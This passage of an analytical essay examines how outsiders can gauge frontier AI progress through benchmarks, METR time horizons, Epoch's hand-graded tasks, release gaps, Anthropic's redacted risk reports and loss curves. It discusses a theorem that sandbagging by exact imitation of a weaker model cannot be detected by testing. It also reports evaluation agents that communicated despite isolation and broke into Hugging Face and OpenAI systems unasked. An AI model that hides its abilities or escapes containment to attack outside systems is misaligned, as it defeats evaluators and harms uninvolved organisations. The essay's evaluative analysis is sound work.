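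The first inequality can fail if a developer trains a model on tasks very similar to those in the test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to teaching pupils to pass a school exam. A high score then shows that the model can do the test, but not that it can do the wider job the test is meant to represent.

Some tests have also become so easy that they no longer separate the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. Other tests still leave room for higher scores. On OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra, against 65.7% for an earlier model that took almost twice as long.

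### Could a model hide an ability?

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately does badly on a test. Researchers have already fine-tuned models to roughly match the scores of weaker ones. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) proves a general limit on detecting sandbagging.

The proof treats a test as an interaction between two parties, each of which can tell some things apart but not others. Someone with normal colour vision can sort red and green cards as a colour-blind person would, but a colour-blind person can't sort them as someone with normal vision would, and an examiner who shows enough cards will detect the difference. A test can therefore prove that a model is able to draw a distinction, but it can't prove that a model is unable to unless the model cooperates.

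If a stronger model imitates a weaker one exactly, it gives the same answer to every question. An examiner who initially saw a 10% chance of sandbagging should still see a 10% chance after a million questions. Asking harder questions or pressing the model to try harder doesn't help. Mahran also shows that one natural test for concealment would flag models that really are weak and pass a model that pretends to be only as capable as its examiner.

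The theorem does not show that any released model hides abilities. It also assumes that the model can predict exactly how a weaker one would answer, which may be difficult in practice. Imperfect imitations leave traces that a better examiner might notice. Mahran mentions experiments that exposed sandbagging by adding random noise to a model's parameters, but outsiders can do this only if they have the parameters.

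### METR's time horizons

The best-known attempt to turn test results into something meaningful is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to the models. It then fitted a curve for each model, which we can write as

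chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)ᵇ)

where t is how long the task takes a person, H is the time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a horizon of 40 hours has an 80% chance of success only on tasks of 10 hours or less.

The shape of the curve METR fits to a model's results can affect its time horizon as much as the results themselves. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR gave it a horizon of 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. People were comparing the best models using only 14 tasks.

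METR (2026) reported in January that it had enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. None took over 30 hours, and METR (2026) estimated in March that the choice of tasks alone could often make a horizon wrong by a factor of two in either direction. By then the suite was almost too easy for the best models. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains that there were few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. She had predicted in January that the best horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, but by early March she thought this was much too low.

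In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, since timing three experts on each of twenty 40-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

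Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, though they rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", and models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

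Measuring models is getting harder because tasks that challenge the best ones take too long to time properly, and many of the abilities that matter for automated research can't be tested with answers a computer can check. METR has only a few judgement tasks, so it can't yet say how fast models are improving at them.

Two outside analysts have checked the method. One of them, ErnestScribbler (2026), found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that allowing for uncertainty in the human times never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the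 data to check.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks taking two minutes. Equal steps on METR's chart therefore need not reflect equal gains in ability. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, although both rises are tenfold.

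Together, these checks support the claim that models are improving quickly at tasks with checkable answers, but they give much less support to any particular claim about how far a model is from a threshold. The figures can also arrive late. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR may take some time to measure a new public model, or may skip it.

### Equal scores, unequal work

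Epoch AI has tried a more laborious method. It gives models tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and people grade the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task.

In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, for example, Astra set the length limit so low that 22% of runs ended without an answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was studying. Epoch had dropped one simple task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could now usually do it.

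Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on Epoch's capability index, but on the hand-graded tasks Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models matched a contractor, though not an employee, at analysing a data centre. In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the main findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people, which is a reason not to use models as graders.

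An index can conceal such differences because it is an average. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 164, but on software alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. For an earlier pair of models, Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* puts Fable 5 only two points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro on the index, but its success rate on a set of real software tasks was 80.3%, against 58.6%.

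Hand grading does not settle which developer is ahead either. Kan and colleagues, who used tasks from 14 specialist suppliers, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. Epoch's tasks reflect the work of one small research group, and a 17-point difference on them might disappear on tasks from chip design or law. Epoch's results probably deserve more weight if the concern is automated research, since much of an AI researcher's work is planning and running experiments.

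The gap between how models perform on tests and at real work may be much larger than either exercise suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. Naam estimates that models can do real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. Projections from the same models' benchmark scores give task lengths of roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

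The direction of this result is believable, and OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. The size is more doubtful. Naam did not have METR's measurements for these models and estimated them from the models' scores on Epoch's index. Employees also sometimes set tasks that are vague or impossible, and failure on those is weak evidence about the model's ability.

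Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring how much a model speeds people up. In a pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning models. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Any outsider could repeat this with public models. But the study used only one task, and because it compared two models, it doesn't show how much faster people work with either one than without AI.

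### Claude Mythos Preview and the release gap

All these results come from models that the testers could use. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was better than any model it sold to the public, but let only selected organisations use it. The public first got a model of that class in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5.

Anthropic has its own version of Epoch's index, which includes internal benchmarks. Its best models up to Opus 4.6, released in February, had gained about 13.6 points a year along a fairly straight line. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, and

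5.8 / 13.6 × 12 ≈ 5 months

so it arrived about five months early by the old trend. Nine days after the announcement, Anthropic released a new public model, Opus 4.7, which was only one point above the line. An outsider who had nothing but the public models would have seen no change of pace.

People could not tell from Mythos Preview how fast Anthropic was now progressing. Anthropic estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast if the change began with Opus 4.5, or 4.3 times as fast if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6. Anthropic credited the improvement to its human researchers but gave few details. Mythos Preview may also have been a one-time jump from training a larger model, in which case progress would return to its usual speed.

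The gap has continued with later models. METR (2026) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and recorded its observations on 23 September. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR published this assessment on 9 November, the day Anthropic released the model and 47 days after METR recorded its observations.

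Early testers may also see an unfinished model. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), an online commentary, uses a METR chart to compare two such early versions with public models of the same dates. The scores differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, which dprkay equates to about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. Outsiders can measure the release gap only afterwards, unless a developer lets them examine its internal models, as Anthropic let METR do in autumn 2026.

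### The proofs of 2026

The closest equivalent in AI to a nuclear test is a feat that nobody had managed before and that anybody can check.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The community that maintains Lean certified the proof the next day.

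The proof established beyond dispute that Anthropic's AI could contribute to mathematics of the highest difficulty. Most of the usual doubts about tests don't apply to it. The model can't have memorised the answer, because nobody knew it. Poor elicitation doesn't matter once the model has succeeded, and the result doesn't depend on a grader's opinion.

A proof does not show how much of the work the AI did alone. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. A proof also doesn't show how many other problems a developer tried without success. Five announced proofs could come from ten attempts or a thousand, which would imply very different abilities.

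Developers also choose when to announce a proof, and outsiders can't detect an unannounced one the way they can detect a nuclear test. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that on 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central problem in theoretical computer science since the 1970s. OpenAI may have had its proof ready and published it only when Anthropic did, or it may have found one very quickly. Outsiders can't tell which from the proofs, and the answer would change their view of how close the two companies are.

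Some feats reveal something about unreleased models. According to The Quantum Insider, in November the startup Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which is about the limits of quantum computers. Outsiders can investigate feats by public models more easily because they can try to repeat them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, credits Fable 5.2 with solving two open problems in theoretical physics, one largely by itself.

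A proof in mathematics is weak evidence about other dangerous capabilities. The speed-up that Epoch AI found was mostly in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Designing a useful evaluation is a different sort of work, and METR's staff judged that models were still poor at it the week Alpöge released the proof. Unlike a nuclear test, which demonstrates the weapon itself, a company's proof of the Riemann hypothesis demonstrates only one of several abilities that automated research would need.

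### The Hugging Face break-in

Accidents are useful evidence because the developer doesn't choose them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which was not involved in the evaluation. METR investigated and found that agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another.

The incident showed that the agents could attack a real organisation's systems, and it is more convincing evidence of this than a score on a set of exercises. It also showed that they would do so without being asked, which tests of ability usually don't measure.

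Outsiders will hear about some accidents but not others. Once the agents had got into another company's systems, OpenAI could not have relied on keeping this secret. The same month, during the same kind of evaluation, agents also got into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. In November, dprkay shared a brief OpenAI report about that breach. If OpenAI had not published it, few people outside the company could have found out.

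Accidents are also weak evidence of which developer is ahead. A company that runs thousands of agents in risky tests will have more accidents than an equally capable company that runs fewer or contains them better. A rival's lack of accidents is no evidence that its models could not cause one.

### How far behind are Chinese developers?

Governments also use public models to judge how far behind a rival is. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on nearly all of them, and its lead was largest in software and cybersecurity.

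Analysts usually express such a difference in months by finding the date when the leader's public model first reached the follower's present score. Epoch used this method to estimate a delay of six or seven months for the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in cybersecurity. Measurement error can change these estimates considerably. If horizons double every 3.6 months, mismeasuring one model's horizon by a factor of two changes the estimated delay by 3.6 months. *How to game the METR plot* warned against drawing conclusions about the United States and China from so few tasks.

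The comparison also leaves out what both sides have not released:

delay between best models = delay between public models + leader's release gap − follower's release gap

A follower's public models might trail the leader's by six months, while the leader's best internal model is two months ahead of its best public one. If the follower releases everything at once, it is actually eight months behind. If it also holds a model back for two months, it is six months behind. American analysts know something about how long American companies hold models back, but much less about how long Chinese companies do.

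Outsiders can test Chinese models better than American ones in one respect. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so a tester can download them, remove their safeguards, fine-tune them and look for sandbagging with methods that need the weights. The result is still a lower bound on what the model can do, but it should be closer to the truth than a result from a model the tester can only query.

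#### Borrowed ability

A follower's scores can also come partly from distilling the leader's models. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to the technology site The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that an American official considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

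Test scores don't show how much of a model's ability came from distillation, but the answer affects how an outsider should interpret them. Suppose a Chinese model is 7 points behind on an index that rises 14 points a year, a delay of six months. If 5 of its points came from distillation, the developer would be 12 points behind without them, a delay of about ten months.

Which figure matters depends on the question. Six months is the right one for judging whether the model could help with a cyberattack, since an ability learned from another company's model is just as dangerous. If the question is what would happen if American companies stopped releasing their best models, the figure should be ten months or more, because the developer would have to make further progress by itself. The effect might take some time to appear, since the developer could still train on the data it had already collected.

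Distillation also makes it harder to predict from a rapidly shrinking gap whether a follower will overtake the leader. A company that learns mostly from a rival's outputs can catch up quickly and then stall just behind it, but it may also be using the time it saves to build up its own research. Outsiders would see the same scores in either case until the follower had to work without the rival's outputs or passed the rival.

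## What developers disclose and what evaluators with access find

In 2026 several groups tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Outside researchers used public models and company statements, Anthropic published its own view in August, and METR then spent eleven weeks reviewing the company's records. Nobody knows the true figure, so we can't score these estimates as Miller scored the nuclear ones, but we can compare them to see how much difference access made.

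### What outsiders expected

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

Much larger numbers came out of Anthropic, but they described how much work its staff got done, not how fast its models improved. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined a reported fourfold gain. It said AI was very unlikely to be as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

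Anthropic also reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, still thought the figure was informative. All of Kwa's economic models implied that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, provided the new code was as good as the old and no wordier. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

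### Two versions of the August report

On 14 August Anthropic published a risk report covering events up to 15 July. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) notes that the company also acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks from autonomous AI.

METR read a private version that was less definite than the public "less than two". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

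The wording mattered because a doubling is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research. A reader of the public sentence could not have told whether the company was at 1.3 or 1.97. The public version left out doubts that were in the private one, as happened with the American estimate on Iraq in 2002, but here the omission reassured people.

Anthropic has a trust that can request an outside review of these reports. A commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust had not requested one for this report.

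### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for data analysis. The team interviewed staff and saw data on each stage of training. It neither asked for nor received a chance to try Anthropic's unreleased models, so it relied on the company's records of how they performed.

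METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models or method. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

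Access did help show whether Anthropic's pace of progress had changed lastingly. As Mowshowitz explains, someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos Preview and then returned to its old pace. The scores of later internal models made that hard to believe, but they did not settle how large the lasting change was. dprkay replotted METR's data and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace also fitted quite well.

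| Estimate | Speed-up | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's expectation for 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 | Expected speed-up in 2026 |
| August report, public version | Less than 2 | Effect of AI on Anthropic's research |
| August report, private version | Just below 2, possibly above | Effect of AI on Anthropic's research |
| METR, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Index scores compared with the earlier pace, whatever the cause |
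| METR, including other developers' models | 1.4 | Index scores compared with the earlier pace, whatever the cause |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) | Progress on well-specified tasks, whatever the cause |

Greenblatt's expectation now looks too low, but METR's evidence doesn't rule out the top of that range.

### Is it 1.9 or 1.4?

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. Adding models can change every model's score, because the index's difficulty rating for each benchmark depends on how well the models do on it.

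One of METR's two explanations for the gap is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low. If they missed some of its progress, the old pace was faster and the acceleration since then is smaller. dprkay puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. A 1.9-fold acceleration would mean that the old pace was about 15 points a year, and a 1.4-fold acceleration would mean about 21.

The other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A benchmark looks easier than it is when many developers have trained for it, and this could distort the scores of a model whose developer has not. In that case, 1.9 would be the better guide to Anthropic's progress.

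Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's hand-graded tasks, which gives some support to the second explanation. But a difference between two models in late 2026 is weak evidence about Anthropic's scores in 2024.

EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks its estimate of the acceleration could be too high. Possible reasons include an unusually slow period at Anthropic before October 2025 and training that fits the benchmarks too closely.

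### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

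If the pace of progress has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast. METR's findings are therefore consistent with Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for Anthropic's speed-up. The pace of progress roughly doubled once at each company, in 2024 at OpenAI, when it introduced reasoning models, and in late 2025 at Anthropic. On this view, Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, and AI coding assistants may have had little to do with the speed-up.

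METR's guess of 80% does not resolve this objection, because readers can't see most of the evidence behind it. The pace of progress over the next year or two may help show which explanation is right. If the cause is a late gain from reinforcement learning, the pace should rise once and then hold steady, as seems to have happened at OpenAI after 2024. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the pace should keep rising. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year.

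### Faster researchers and faster progress

In informal polls on the company's chat system, Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how this could be true even if progress has only doubled.

Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add up. If total growth doubles while compute grows no faster than before, then

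speed-up in algorithmic progress = 2 + (earlier growth from compute / earlier growth from algorithms)

If compute used to contribute 50% to 100% as much as algorithms, algorithmic progress must be 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, it has to increase by the square of the speed-up. Cotra allows for a speed-up of two to three times, which would take four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that it would now take about ten times as much labour.

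The result is close to the 12 in the polls, but this is weak confirmation. Staff voted with emoji reactions, METR gave their answers little weight, and Cotra thinks a figure well above or below ten is also plausible. The calculation also assumes AI caused the whole doubling. Still, if Cotra is roughly right, the gain by October was larger than the fourfold gain that Redwood Research's author found so unlikely in April.

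### What the redactions hide

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can check the index scores and the method behind the 1.9 figure, but they can't see several key measures of training, the estimates of algorithmic progress, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up are also largely hidden.

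The agreement limited what Anthropic could conceal by giving METR the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is more than readers of the public version of the 2002 Iraq estimate knew.

McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic said it redacted details that could help other developers. That is plausible, because a list of the methods that improved its models would be valuable to a rival. But outsiders can't tell whether that reason covers every redaction, and Anthropic alone decided what to remove.

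One later disclosure suggests that secrecy of this kind may not last, since a developer has less to lose by disclosing information once a rival has done so. A commentator quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, who had no inside information, strongly suspected that the full assessment contained Anthropic's pretraining loss. Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December, a month after METR's assessment and less than two weeks after OpenAI published its own figures.

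Readers also have to rely on METR's independence. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR has said that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which is a motive for evaluators to be lenient even if they are unpaid.

The findings also come out late. METR published its review of the August report on the same day, 5 November. The report covers models that Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days before the review was published. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's best score would have risen about nine points in that time.

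AP (2026) gave many readers a simpler version of the result. It reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks.

### The February report

In its earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but did not accept the report's argument for that conclusion. Outsiders could learn this because METR was free to explain its objections.

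One of its main objections concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. The sample was small, the answers allowed too little detail, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work.

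The public could not have found the miscounted answer, because Anthropic's report only summarized the survey. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on evidence of this kind, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic planned to revise the report after the review.

By autumn METR had much better evidence, but readers could follow less of its reasoning. They could judge its February criticisms for themselves, but someone who doubted the 80% figure in November had no way to examine most of the evidence for it.

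### The threshold in a share prospectus

In the first week of November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned in its registration statement that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

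Anthropic's public statements went from "not yet" to "met" in less than three months, but the facts may have changed much less. Its private estimate in August was already just below two, and its policy allows a forecast to meet the threshold.

Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's estimate of about two supports this view but doesn't prove it, because the policy compares current progress with the fastest earlier pace that Anthropic sustained without much help from AI. If the company was unusually slow before October 2025, its recent progress would be less than double that fastest pace.

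The forecasts Anthropic relied on are also among the details it had removed from METR's assessment. Outsiders can confirm that the company says it has met the threshold, but they can't check whether its expectations are reasonable.

### What a loss curve can show

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that developers set common limits based on pretraining loss. Each developer would stop at a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in reply, and agrees that loss is an excellent research tool. Its great weakness as a limit is that it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning.

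Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, the 22-point difference is about 19 months of progress, which someone tracking only the loss would have missed.

Lorica reports that Anthropic worries a limit on loss could also lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems, or to use the wait to find better training methods.

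Conversely, loss can make a company seem to have sped up more than it has. At the two rates Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's figures, loss would have fallen by about 0.07 in the three and a quarter years before the break in February 2026, and by 0.12 in the nine months after it.

In *gw's Shortform*, the online commentator gw (2026) thinks the cause may be mundane. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research at once and use computing power it had been unable to exploit. If so, the long-run average is a better guide. A fall of 0.19 over four years averages about 0.047 a year, twice the slow rate but less than a third of the fast one.

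The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of held-out text was small. It also changed how it splits text into fragments when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, but that change came long before the break in 2026 and can't easily explain it.

Capability indexes, including Epoch's, show no matching break, which is also puzzling. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes an explanation METR suggested on 5 December. Loss measures how well a model predicts one fragment of text at a time, but in most tests the model can write many, and models may differ in how well they use that extra output. METR presented this as a hypothesis, in a note it had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

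Loss is therefore a useful early sign that something has changed in a company's pretraining. An outsider still needs test results to know what the models can do, and information about the company's research to know why they improved.

### What else companies could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 measures that would provide more information about the research itself. Companies could track how researchers divide their time, how many researchers they employ, which decisions they leave to AI, and what share of their research spending goes on equipment instead of people. If AI is replacing researchers, that share should rise. The paper recommends using several measures together because each can mislead on its own.

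Outsiders could estimate a few of these, such as staff numbers and the use of computing power, from public sources. For the more sensitive ones, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps with only industry-wide totals published. Confidential reporting would meet part of Anthropic's objection to disclosure, since officials could see the figures without rivals seeing them. But an industry-wide total could hide the fact that one company was far ahead.

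Someone also needs to check the figures that developers disclose voluntarily. METR planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Bot Mutiny reports that the company dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

Developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate their progress. Fast progress attracts investors, customers and staff, but admitting to a dangerous capability invites regulation, and disclosing a breakthrough can show rivals what is possible. Anthropic's August wording is consistent with wanting to sound further from its threshold. Its November statement could have appealed to investors, but the company was also warning them of a serious risk.

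A motive alone does not show that a statement is false. It helps to ask what the speaker would lose by being wrong. For someone who cares only about the consequences, a false statement pays if

gain > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

An embarrassing admission passes this test easily, because the speaker has little to gain from inventing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one from the August report. For eleven months, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on the contractor chats. The report also revealed Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic had no plans to sell. That admission was less embarrassing, since it also advertised that the company had more than it was selling.

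OpenAI's loss figures are a mixed case. Publishing them helped competitors, as Pachocki acknowledged, but they also made OpenAI's recent progress look spectacular.

| Source | What a false statement could cost the speaker | Why it may still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed employee quoted in the press | Little, unless the employer identifies them | The employee may know only one team's work |
| Named whistleblower | A career, and possibly a lawsuit | The person may be sincere but mistaken |
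| Company report or blog post | Reputation, if anyone can check it | The company chooses what to include |
| Securities filing | Lawsuits from investors and regulators | Leaving out a risk usually costs more than overstating one |
| Complaint in a lawsuit | Little, if the claim has some basis | The plaintiff may have no inside information |
| Sworn testimony | Criminal penalties for lying | Witnesses answer only what they are asked |

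Staff who speak anonymously can be right, and may be the first to reveal an unreleased model. But their reports deserve much more weight if they contain details that someone else can check, such as a date or a test score. When nobody can check a story, a source with something to gain can make it up, as the defector known as Curveball did when he described mobile weapons laboratories in Iraq. Several employees who repeat the same internal rumour are not independent witnesses.

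Legal protection for whistleblowers makes their reports more useful only if it reduces the risks of telling the truth more than it reduces the risks of lying. A law can do this by protecting people who had reasonable grounds for what they reported.

A securities filing is better evidence that a company takes a risk seriously than that the danger already exists. Investors can sue a company for hiding a danger that later harms them, but they seldom sue over a warning about one that never came. Anthropic's statement that it had met its threshold therefore deserves less weight than it would if investors were as likely to sue over false warnings as over false reassurance.

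Revenue is harder to invent, because auditors can check it against customers' payments. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the combined revenue of leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the first part of 2026. But the growth rate rose partly because Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, became a larger share of the total. Such a shift can raise the combined growth rate even if no single company's growth speeds up.

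Governments can also demand evidence that companies would not volunteer. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR assessment and whatever else the company knows. If lawmakers kept the material confidential, they could examine the evidence behind METR's conclusions without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

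## Finding computing capacity that nobody has declared

METR could study Anthropic because it knew where the company was and the company let it in. Analysts who estimate a data centre's power from its cooling equipment also need to know which building to look at. Neither method works if a government or company trains a dangerous model at a site nobody else knows about. How large could such a site be before outsiders found it?

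### Counting the missing chips

The world's stock of chips limits how much undeclared computing capacity there can be. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China. Some of the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies that Epoch can name, and others have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more work could trace most of these 3.4 million, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

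Nobody can train a model on chips that don't exist, so

largest hidden cluster ≤ chips made − chips accounted for

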